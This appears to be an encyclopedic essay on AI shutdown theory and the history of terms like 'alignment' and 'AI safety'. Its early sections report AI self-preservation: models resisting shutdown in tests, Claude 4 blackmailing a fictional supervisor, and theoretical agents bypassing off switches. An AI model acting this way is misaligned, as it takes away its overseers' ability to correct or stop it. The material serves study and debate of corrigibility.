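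Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's actions. When the operator forces the robot to stop outside, Q-learning still uses the value of the best action there, which is to pick up the box. If discounting is ignored, Q-learning values a trip at 1 point, so the robot keeps going out. Sarsa includes the forced stops and values a trip at 0.5 points, so the robot stays in. Replacing the forced action in Sarsa's formula with one the robot's own policy would have chosen solves the problem. The proofs also require that interruptions leave the agent enough opportunity to explore, so the chance that the override takes effect can rise to certainty only gradually.

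Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate, and offered this as a counterexample to Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. The counterexample is narrow, because they assumed that the designers had written a correct reward function, whereas the original argument is about machines with the wrong goal. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it also has no reason to protect the button, a weakness it shares with Armstrong's earlier idea. They also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, could easily be made safe in this way. Developers now mostly use such methods for reinforcement learning on language models.

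### The off-switch game

Stuart Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley tried to give the machine a positive reason to keep its switch. In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person wants. It is considering an action worth U to her, and it has three choices:

- act at once, bypassing the off switch, for a payoff of U;
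- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it, for a payoff of U, or switch the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

Suppose the robot thinks U is equally likely to be +10 or −8. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person always decides correctly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. The robot gains 4 points over acting at once by leaving its switch alone.

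The general theorem is that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. I. J. Good, who had predicted the intelligence explosion, proved a very similar theorem in 1967, that under certain assumptions free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff. To this robot, someone reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan is bad. If the switch were triggered at random, as by lightning, the robot would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to keep the switch.

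People make mistakes, though. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth

5(1 − e) − 4e = 5 − 9e.

Once e exceeds 4/9, this is less than 1, and the robot does better by acting without asking. Its tolerance for error shrinks quickly as it becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Error rate above which it stops waiting |
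|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 | 44% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A robot that is completely certain defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed a more realistic person, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × D − |μ| × C,

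where D measures how strongly her approval depends on how good the action really is, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning human favour waiting, while confidence in a plan that she often overrules favours going ahead. Sometimes that is what people would want. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not offer the child a big red off switch.

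Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible, because it would then be useless. Its uncertainty loses more value when it has more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that the person is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

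The off-switch game made obedience a consequence of trying to help, and gave researchers a small model whose assumptions they could change one at a time. But it starts from a machine that is trying to maximise what people really value, and the original argument was that nobody knows how to build one. Soares and colleagues had already warned that uncertainty alone wouldn't be enough. Their example was a machine that maximises people's internal satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether people prefer opiates or stimulants, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

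### Why the robot might not defer

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the general theory behind the off-switch game. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 points or −50, depending on what the person wants, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's formula makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The robot treats the formula as certain, so it takes the risky action even though the person tells it to shut down. Half of the faulty robots face the bad outcome, so the average loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points. That is more than the person could gain, so she would do better never to switch the robot on.

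A wrong prior, or starting belief about what people want, can do the same damage. The robot defers because it is uncertain, so it won't defer about things it is wrongly certain of. This is a serious objection because off switches exist for situations in which something else has already failed. Carey preferred a small, separately verified component that forces the robot to obey. With that component, the person in the example has a strategy worth 0.9 points on average, unless the robot can find a way to avoid the override.

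Even a flawless robot may have reason to bypass the switch if it knows something the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrated this with an assistant that has some code for deleting files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

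| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes only when she has version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. The user is therefore better off with an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her.

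Garber and colleagues proved that giving the human a little more information can make the assistant defer less, even though it could always defer if she knew everything it knew. A short message can have the same effect. This matters for the original argument, which is about machines that know far more than their overseers. It also shows that obedience and helpfulness can conflict even when the assistant's goal is not wrong.

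*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) questioned the assumptions behind the theorem. Good's result holds for agents that maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn, in case the evidence misleads it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a machine should allow for errors in its own updating.

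A machine that values learning may still not defer to its owner. In Neth's example, an assistant thinks a hotel booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40, while asking first and following her answer is worth 40.5 if her answer is always reliable. If there is more than about a 1.2% chance that she misspeaks or misjudges what she wants, the assistant should book without asking. It would still be willing to hear her answer, but it would book even if she said no.

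That may be good judgment if the assistant's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify people's values correctly, and getting the prior right is presumably just as hard. Russell had described the theorem as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI. Neth thinks such proofs must either make strong assumptions, and give guarantees that may not apply to real machines, or make weak assumptions that apply widely but prove little.

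### Machines that don't mind how long they run

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Elliott Thornley returned to the question of which preferences would make an agent leave its button alone. He proved three theorems showing that agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, even when they must give up something else they value to do so. The conditions include transitivity (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and planning ahead by predicting its own later choices. The agent must also care only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. If an agent meets the conditions and prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will reliably stop people from pressing the button.

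Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, a machine that hears an urgent request has learned that carrying on may be disastrous, and if it cares at all about what people want, it won't be indifferent to disobeying them. This is a good reply for machines that are roughly on people's side, but it doesn't help with Carey's faulty robot, which hears the request and is certain that the person is wrong. Thorstad answers that anyone who expects such machines has to argue for that separately, since the theorem gives no reason to expect them.

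Thornley's own solution is an agent that has preferences between futures of the same length but none between futures of different lengths, so it lacks the preference about when to be shut down that causes the problem. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. They differ from indifference because a small improvement to one option usually doesn't settle the choice. Someone who can't choose between careers in law and music usually still can't choose if the law firm offers an extra $10 a year, whereas someone who was indifferent would take the law job. Similarly, an agent that won the lottery would still have no preference for a longer life, even though its life had become more valuable.

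Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on small reinforcement learning agents, in experiments that Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins on a grid and could press a button to make the game last longer. Their reward was designed to discourage them from favouring one length of game. The researchers measured neutrality as

−Σ p(l) log₂ p(l),

where p(l) is the probability that the agent's game has length l. With two possible lengths, this is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness was the share of the available coins that the agent collected, given the length of its game. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

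Thorstad points out that this definition of usefulness ignores the coins an agent forgoes by ending the game early. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 10. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 10, while a neutral agent averages 5.5, yet both get perfect scores for usefulness. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. How much it matters depends on how often useful work requires a machine to prolong its own operation, which can't be learned from experiments with coins on a grid. The neutral agent also still delays its shutdown half the time. Training has removed its motive for doing so, in the hope that it won't go to any trouble to resist.

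### Do language models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude 4 had blackmailed a fictional supervisor who was planning to shut it down. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues then gave thirteen leading models a task and warned them that they would be shut down before finishing it. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time.

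Critics blamed the instructions, because the models had been told to finish the task but not clearly told to let the shutdown interrupt it. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that even clearer instructions could eliminate resistance in the three models they tested. Ambiguity therefore explains most of the original result, but it explains Grok 4's behavior less well, since that model still resisted 67% of the time when told that shutdown should happen even if it interfered with the task.

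*ShutdownMod* (2026), by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley, reports far lower rates from a much larger set of tests. The 63,000 tests covered seven models in three settings. Across all models, the models failed to comply in 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of tests in the three settings. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

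Those models could check whether a request was genuine. In one setting without that option, Qwen's rate was 47.5%, and Fable 5's was 23.0%, compared with zero when it could check. Models that didn't comply often gave no reason. Others said that the request was suspicious, that the task took priority or that the work was nearly done, and some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine. But a model that stops for anyone is also a problem. When Biyani and colleagues tried 32 unauthorised requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 and Qwen for none.

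Parts of this resemble the theory. Models that put the task first behave a little like Omohundro's chess robot, and the off-switch game implies that an agent should defer less when it trusts the signal less. However, the lower deference is predictable without a theorem, because developers train models to distrust instructions from unknown sources.

Thornley's theorem fits the 2025 results poorly. Wording a request more clearly would not remove an agent's preference to keep running, but it would stop a system from resisting if the system was only trying to obey two conflicting instructions. Resistance also did not keep growing with ability, although one might have expected it to from Turner and Tadepalli's view that better learners are more likely to seek power. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5 but hardly resisted at all.

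None of this refutes the theorems, which are about agents with settled goals that shutdown would frustrate. The tests record only whether a model stops, and Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons don't establish its motives. If a model usually stops, it could be because it has no goal that shutdown would frustrate, because its developers trained it to stop when asked, or because it recognised that it was being tested.

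## The names: from "Friendly AI" to "alignment", "AI safety" and "AI security"

The field has several definitions of "aligned", and a model that stops when told to meets some of them but not others. The people who restated AI risk for machine learning researchers also kept renaming it, usually because the old name had put off one audience or attracted the wrong one.

### "Friendly AI"

Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term "Friendly AI" for readers who already took superintelligence seriously. In his early design, as Burden et al. describe it, the machine's main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would refine its idea of friendliness from experience. People at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, later explained that the name was always meant to cover the whole technical problem, including how to direct a powerful machine toward any goal at all. But "friendly" made the work sound like it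 was only about choosing nice values.

Academics had their own names for making machines behave well. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) lists several, including "machine ethics", "robot ethics", "roboethics", "machine morals", "cyborg ethics" and "ethicALife".

### "Value alignment" and "aligned"

The phrase "value alignment" was in use before people applied it to existential risk. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, started from the principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates work to an agent with different aims and has to motivate it to serve the principal's. Here the principal is a user and the agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things. They proved that it is always possible to create the conditions for trust between the two. The paper appeared in AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents*,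 alongside papers on a driver's assistant for cars and on how monkeys learn safely. Few researchers cited it, and it isn't clear whether it influenced anyone who used the phrase later.

Stuart Russell brought the phrase to a wide audience in an online essay in November 2014. He wanted AI researchers to pursue intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, rather than pure intelligence, and compared this to nuclear fusion, where containing the reaction is part of the research. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he called combining "provably" with "human values" deliberately provocative, because human values may always remain somewhat mysterious. He hoped machines could learn most of them by watching people. For example, a household robot that sees its owner grind coffee every morning and then look happy should conclude that people value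 coffee.

Russell's examples gave companies a reason to care. A robot that cooks the cat because the fridge is empty and the children are hungry would ruin the market for household robots. In the online magazine Edge, he mentioned "species-ending problems" but called the needs of domestic robots and self-driving cars a "much more immediate reason" to study value alignment. Someone who accepted only the second reason could still do the research. In 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a leading machine learning conference, formally defined the problem as a game in which a person and a robot are both rewarded according to the person's reward function, which the robot doesn't know at first. The off-switch game came from the same theory.

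MIRI changed its vocabulary at almost the same time as Russell's essay appeared. Drafts of its research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. The agenda, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. When MIRI rewrote the document in 2017, it changed "Superintelligence" in the title to "Machine Intelligence". MIRI left out the word "value" so that people wouldn't think teaching a machine values was the whole problem. It also worried that "value alignment" could suggest that people and machines each have values and need to compromise.

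Accounts differ on who came up with the name "alignment". One person at MIRI remembers Russell suggesting it to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. According to another account, MIRI and Russell introduced it together, and according to a third, Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for a good word. When asked at a later event, Russell said he had not coined the name. The accounts are compatible if Russell passed on a phrase already in circulation, but nobody has shown where he got it.

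Russell didn't stay with the word either. He later preferred "provably beneficial" AI, and the subtitle of his 2019 book refers to "the problem of control". "Values" was also easy to misread. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he had to explain that nobody he knew of in the field wanted to put a single universal set of human values into a machine.

### "AI control" and "intent alignment"

Paul Christiano at first called his subject "AI control", after the "control problem" in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. That name covers any way of coping with a machine whose goals may differ from its operator's, including locking it in a secure box. Some people disliked the name because it suggested that the machine was already hostile and had to be forced to submit. After an email discussion with MIRI staff in 2017, Christiano switched to "alignment", and in April 2018 he published a definition under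 which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, he used the more specific name "intent alignment".

The important word in Christiano's definition is "trying". Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its owner likes them, when the owner prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned, since it was trying to get what its owner wanted. Telling it about the oranges would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. The definition also leaves out boxes and other restraints, which stop a machine from doing what it wants without changing what it wants.

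Yudkowsky used "alignment" much more broadly, for the whole study of how to build advanced machines so that running them leads to good outcomes. Christiano thought this was far too broad because nearly everyone in AI believes their work leads to good outcomes, so the term would cover research on ethics and even research that only makes systems more capable. Critics of his own definition replied that it left out problems they considered urgent, such as protecting people's values from manipulation by other AIs. They feared that calling these matters of competence would make them sound less important. Christiano agreed that a definition shouldn't decide what researchers work on first, but he still wanted a name for the narrower problem.

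Neither side could settle the argument by pointing to the word's original meaning. Yudkowsky's institute had used the word first, but its 2014 definition was about a system's goals and so was close to Christiano's. The word spread while they argued, as a newsletter and an online forum adopted it in 2018, Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out in 2020, and companies set up alignment teams. In informal Twitter polls, people split fairly evenly over whether "alignment" means that an AI does what its owner intends or that an AI is good.

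### "AI safety" and "existential safety"

University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* credits Roman Yampolskiy, a professor there, with coining "AI safety". Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* traces the term to a paper he presented in 2011, "Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering: Why Machine Ethics Is a Wrong Approach". One source is his own university and the other is an award citation, so they are not strong evidence that nobody used the term earlier. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), he wrote that cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety aims to let none through, a standard he considered unachievable.

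The term became popular for work with a much lower standard. David Krueger, who wrote the 2020 research agenda on existential safety with Andrew Critch, argues in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (Krueger, 2026) that people worried about existential risk adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to make their concern legitimate, by widening it to include "making self-driving cars not crash". His example is "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Dario Amodei's 2016 remark that he avoided extreme scenarios for tactical reasons fits this account, although he also thought that experiments on existing systems were the best way to make progress.

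Widening the meaning of "AI safety" succeeded, but it also diluted the term. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, accepted the label "AI safety" for his own work but did not use "AI existential safety". According to Krueger, people had popularised the longer name to counter the dilution, which had seemed useful a few years before. Krueger is not a neutral source, since he helped to popularise the name, but the 2020 agenda supports his account. Burden et al. define the aim of existential safety as preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally serious as human extinction, which excludes car crashes.

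People had earlier tried to separate the two concerns by dividing safety into "short-term" and "long-term". Krueger also disliked this division, because it grouped research on fairness with research on car crashes, though different people worked on them, and because it assumed that existential risk was far away.

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from safety science, the discipline behind standards for cars and industrial control systems. In that field, a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to people's health, property or the environment. They argue that AI researchers have stretched the word to cover both milder harms, such as damage to mental wellbeing, and new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and existential risk. Krueger thinks self-driving cars diluted "safety", but Fearnley and Habli count the cars as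 part of its ordinary meaning and existential risk as an addition.

Extinction challenges safety engineers' methods more than it adds a new kind of harm, since death is about the oldest concern they have. Engineers usually combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity and then decide whether the result is acceptable, but nobody has accident statistics for superintelligence from which to estimate the likelihood. Fearnley and Habli also differ from Krueger on why the term has stretched. They attribute it largely to the technology, because systems that adapt, converse and reach millions of people can do harm that older machines could not. Both explanations can be true, though strategy explains the choice of name in 2015 better than it explains the name's later use for chatbots and mental health.

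### "AI notkilleveryoneism"

Yudkowsky eventually gave up on "AI safety", complaining that it had come to mean short-term topics that were easy to publish and fund. He campaigned instead for "AI notkilleveryoneism", a name meant for people who already shared his concern and one that would be hard to apply to self-driving cars. MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, used the new name in a March 2023 post but added "(alignment)" after it, presumably because readers needed the older word.

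The name didn't spread far. It implies that the danger is the death of everyone, but some people who expect machines to take control think many humans would survive. Critics pointed out that the movement's members no longer agreed on a name for it. Some of these critics called the members "doomers", which the members considered rude.

The blunt name matches Yudkowsky's standard for alignment, which counts the problem as solved if anyone at all survives the deployment of a truly powerful AI. Russell's test is much stricter, since a household robot that cooks the cat would fail it.

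### What "aligned" can mean

The chatbots of the early 2020s gave "alignment" a large new audience. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* (Krueger, 2026) identifies GPT-3 as the turning point. GPT-3 could already translate words into French, but it didn't follow a plain instruction to do so. Users had to type "Strawberry -> Fraise" and a few similar lines to get it to complete the list with "Pomme". Training on human preferences turned models like this into products, and people called that training "alignment". Krueger recalls that problems researchers had dismissed as nonsense became central to the field almost overnight. But for many newcomers, the word meant getting a language model to do what its users want. That differs from getting it to *want* to do so, since a model may fail simply because it doesn't know how.

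Four ideas are easy to confuse:

- **Intent alignment:** the system is trying to do what a particular person or organisation wants.
- **Value alignment:** the system acts in accordance with someone's values, even where nobody has told it what to do.
- **Assurance:** people have good grounds for believing that the system is aligned, in either sense.
- **Existential safety:** AI does not wipe out humanity or permanently take control of the future away from it.

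A few awkward cases show how far apart they are.

| System | Intent alignment | Value alignment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that refuses to swear | With its developer, but not with the user who asked | Depends on whose values | Hardly affected |
| System that never does anything | No | No | Harmless, but doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous one |
| Hostile system in a secure box | No | No | Safe for as long as the box holds |
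| Powerful system that obeys a would-be dictator | Yes, with the dictator | Possibly with the dictator's values, but not with other people's | Could be lost for good |

The chatbot is hard to classify because "aligned" has to specify with whom. Suppose a novelist wants realistic dialogue for a sailor, but the company has trained its chatbot to be polite. The novelist may call the chatbot misaligned while the company calls it well aligned, and under Christiano's definition both can be right. Assurance is fairly easy here, because the company can ask the chatbot to swear ten thousand times and count the refusals. But the company would learn almost nothing from this about whether the chatbot would resist correction if it were far more capable.

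Some people at the more worried end of the field dislike the word "safety" because a system that never does anything is perfectly safe but leaves the world as dangerous as before. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* accounts for such cases by distinguishing between avoiding the problem, for example by never building superintelligent agents, and handling it without getting the main benefits of superintelligence. The second approach may not last if the world turns out to need those benefits. The essay's definition of a solution doesn't require an AI to share human values.

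Better alignment makes the dictator's system more dangerous, and even complete assurance would reassure only the dictator. Krueger raises the possibility of a coup by a small group with obedient machines, and of a slower danger in which AIs become aligned with companies that care about profit and not about people. He objects to colleagues who talk as if solving alignment were the same as preventing catastrophe, because that assumes such problems won't arise.

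Krueger's main complaint is that the confusions make the situation seem better than it is. When a company calls its model aligned, he writes, it means that the company thinks the model is aligned, not that anyone has convincing proof. People also use "aligned" as a yes-or-no term, although every existing model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour would be tolerable in a much more powerful one. And the word suggests that methods that work on chatbots will work on superintelligence, which other AIs may build quite differently.

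Krueger is right about assurance. Apollo Research, for example, declined to treat GPT-6 Astra's good test results as substantial evidence that the model was aligned. But his history is slightly oversimplified. He writes that people invented "alignment" to pick out the hard technical problem, but MIRI wanted, and got, a neutral word with little content of its own. Researchers who cared about existential risk were disagreeing about its definition years before companies sold chatbots. The word can also make things sound worse or sillier than they are, as when someone calls a polite chatbot misaligned. One commenter on the forum copy of Krueger's first essay would go back to "friendliness", arguing that an ant doesn't need a superior being to be aligned with its goals as long as that being is friendly to ants.

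### "AI security"

On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the new name reflected a focus on serious dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but also said the institute's work "won't change". Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

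In Russell's 2015 list of research topics, "security" meant protecting a system from outsiders who want to manipulate it. Most of the dangers in the British announcement also involve a human wrongdoer. The original argument about AI risk doesn't need one, because its machine does harm by pursuing the goal its makers gave it. But ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this. The institute has kept working on that danger, and has since tested whether leading models can recognise when they are being tested and whether they attack targets other than the one they were given.

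In response to the change, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and argued that using leading models in national security itself threatens national security, because the models are vulnerable to attack.

The American institute dropped the word "safety" from its name on 3 June 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The center would test AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Taken literally, "demonstrable" leaves little room for a danger that nobody can demonstrate until it is too late. The statement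 also says the center would look for "covert, malicious behavior", but mentions this only in connection with AI from adversary countries. Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more relaxed about the change, describing it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as the continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

Krueger blames politics for the move to "security". He argues that the Trump administration and parts of the technology industry linked "AI safety" to left-wing causes, and used this link to dismiss widely shared worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. This was easier because developers had made racial and gender bias an early target of safety work on language models. If he is right, the broad meaning that helped make "AI safety" respectable around 2015 had become a liability ten years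 later. The British announcement specifically excludes work on bias, which fits Krueger's explanation but doesn't prove it. Kyle's own explanation was that the new name suited the institute's focus on serious security risks and matched what the public expected of such a body.

### Misaligned mathematicians

By 2026 people were using the vocabulary of alignment for disputes between groups of people, as well as for machines with the wrong goals. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. AI systems had begun to solve major open problems, and the medallists said the goals of AI companies and mathematicians were "severely misaligned". The companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, while for mathematicians solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding.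 A rushed solution without a proper explanation may not add to that understanding.

The complaint has the same structure as reward hacking, except that the companies are pursuing the proxy. Their systems produced the proofs they were asked for, so the systems may well be aligned by Christiano's definition.

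## Different words for different audiences, and the motte-and-bailey charge

"AI safety" can refer to preventing car crashes or to preventing human extinction. Someone could win agreement about car crashes and then treat it as agreement about extinction. Some critics have accused people who worry about AI of doing this, which they call a motte-and-bailey.

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel named the motte-and-bailey after a type of medieval castle in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a dank stone tower that is easy to defend. The owners retreat to the tower when attackers press hard and return to the land when the attackers give up.

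Shackel accused postmodernists of switching between two meanings of the claim that reality is socially constructed. He said they retreated under criticism to the dull meaning, that people construct their beliefs about the world, and afterwards returned to the exciting one, that people construct the world itself. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander took some credit for popularizing the motte-and-bailey idea.

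### A test for the charge

Shackel's account suggests four conditions for a motte-and-bailey in the debate about AI:

1. One speaker makes both a bold claim and a modest one.
2. The speaker uses the same term for both, such as "AI risk".
3. When someone challenges the bold claim, the speaker defends only the modest one.
4. Later the speaker goes back to the bold claim without having answered the challenge.

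The last condition matters because a speaker who retreats and stays there has simply conceded the point.

Several innocent things look like a motte-and-bailey. A lecturer who simplifies leaves out details but would supply them if asked. A researcher who uses a cleaning robot to explain reward hacking to office managers, and a boat race to explain it to gamers, is making the same claim to both. And if one member of a group expects extinction while another worries only about faulty software, a critic who talks to both may think the group has changed its story.

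Shackel also tested a suspicious word by replacing it with the speaker's own definition. Michel Foucault had defined "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel put that definition into Foucault's grand pronouncements about truth and power, they became ordinary remarks about institutions.

### Two reports of a switch

In July 2023 three AI researchers in Montreal and a vice president of Google published *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay against making extinction by AI a global priority. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that such an extinction was very unlikely, though they did not call it impossible. They reasoned partly that AI depends on people for electricity and chips, and that people would have many chances to intervene before machines could run a whole economy alone. They thought it much more plausible that flawed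 AI could kill millions by accident, for example if someone connected it to nuclear weapons.

That September, the three Montreal researchers told an interviewer that they preferred the phrase "rogue AI takeover" to "existential risk" because they had seen people change the claim partway through a discussion. Dhanya Sridhar described conversations in which someone started with an AI that had its own goals, then switched to a human organisation using a powerful AI. Guillaume Lajoie said that when he explained why he didn't worry much about extinction, people typically brought up other serious harms and implied that he was denying those too.

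These reports are the best evidence for the charge because they are first-hand and describe a retreat, but they don't mention a return to the bold claim or give anyone's exact words. Sridhar's example also has an innocent reading. Someone may believe that people misusing AI and rogue machines could each cause extinction, and move from one danger to the other. That becomes a trick only if the speaker counts agreement about misuse as support for the claim about rogue machines. Lajoie's example is harder to excuse, because he had specified that he meant extinction.

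A harsher accusation came from within the community of people worried about existential risk. One participant in an online discussion said that people at OpenAI were blurring "safety" in the sense of protecting the company's brand with safety from extinction, because this gave them more influence in the company. Another participant offered a less sinister explanation, that researchers who think alignment may matter can't test the long-term harms directly, so they study a related problem that they can test. Researchers would blur the two meanings in either case, so their vocabulary isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

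Companies also face the opposite accusation, that they talk about extinction to draw attention away from ordinary harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that the AI industry protects itself from regulation by flooding public debate with potential future risks. He compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. The motte-and-bailey charge is that people use ordinary harms to protect a claim about extinction. Both accusations could be true, but the evidence for each would have to come from different people's conduct.

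### Is a group one speaker?

Many versions of the charge treat everyone who worries about AI as a single speaker. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) dispute even the popular division into two camps, one worried about present social harms and the other about extinction. They argue that the camps overlap, disagree internally and leave out many people's views. They also object to using "safety" only for extinction, because it implies that a biased policing system is not a safety problem for the people it harms, and to calling a biased hiring system "misaligned", which they consider a euphemism.

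Shackel later pointed out that a motte-and-bailey is a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, rather than a single fallacious argument. People who say they believe the whole doctrine can therefore be criticised even if some of them advance the bold part while others defend the modest part.

That is a good answer when a group has a doctrine. It doesn't work for the 2015 open letter, whose signatories ranged from Eliezer Yudkowsky to Yann LeCun and agreed on little beyond the need for research. It is stronger against an organisation that has a stated position on extinction, if its members defend that position by talking only about software faults.

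### Papers about cleaning robots

The motte-and-bailey charge does not fit "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", though the paper is an obvious target because Dario Amodei, one of its authors, took the possibility of catastrophe seriously. The paper used an office-cleaning robot as its example, argued only for the modest claim, and openly set extreme scenarios aside. Nobody had forced it to retreat from a bolder claim, and Amodei discussed extreme scenarios in a published interview soon afterwards. Making a true, modest claim is not deceptive just because the speaker also believes a bolder one.

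Still, a concern can be public without readers of the papers knowing about it. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that Aaronson admitted in a talk that only months earlier he had thought "AI safety" and "AI ethics" meant roughly the same thing. If he could miss the difference, many readers of papers about robots probably missed it too. Häggström himself characterises AI safety mainly by its focus on existential risk, so he can't fall back on a more modest meaning when challenged.

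The four conditions also miss cases where someone gives one reason for caring about AI and then recommends work that the reason doesn't support. Suppose a recruiter persuades a student that AI matters by describing its military uses, then advises the student to work on learning from human feedback. Those uses give the student a reason to campaign against military AI instead. Participants in one online discussion compared a case like this to a motte-and-bailey, but the recruiter may never retreat from any claim. Papers that cited the security of self-driving cars and then studied imperceptible changes to images had the same gap between reason and work, which could arise without their authors hiding a fear of extinction.

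### "Reward", "optimal" and other suggestive words

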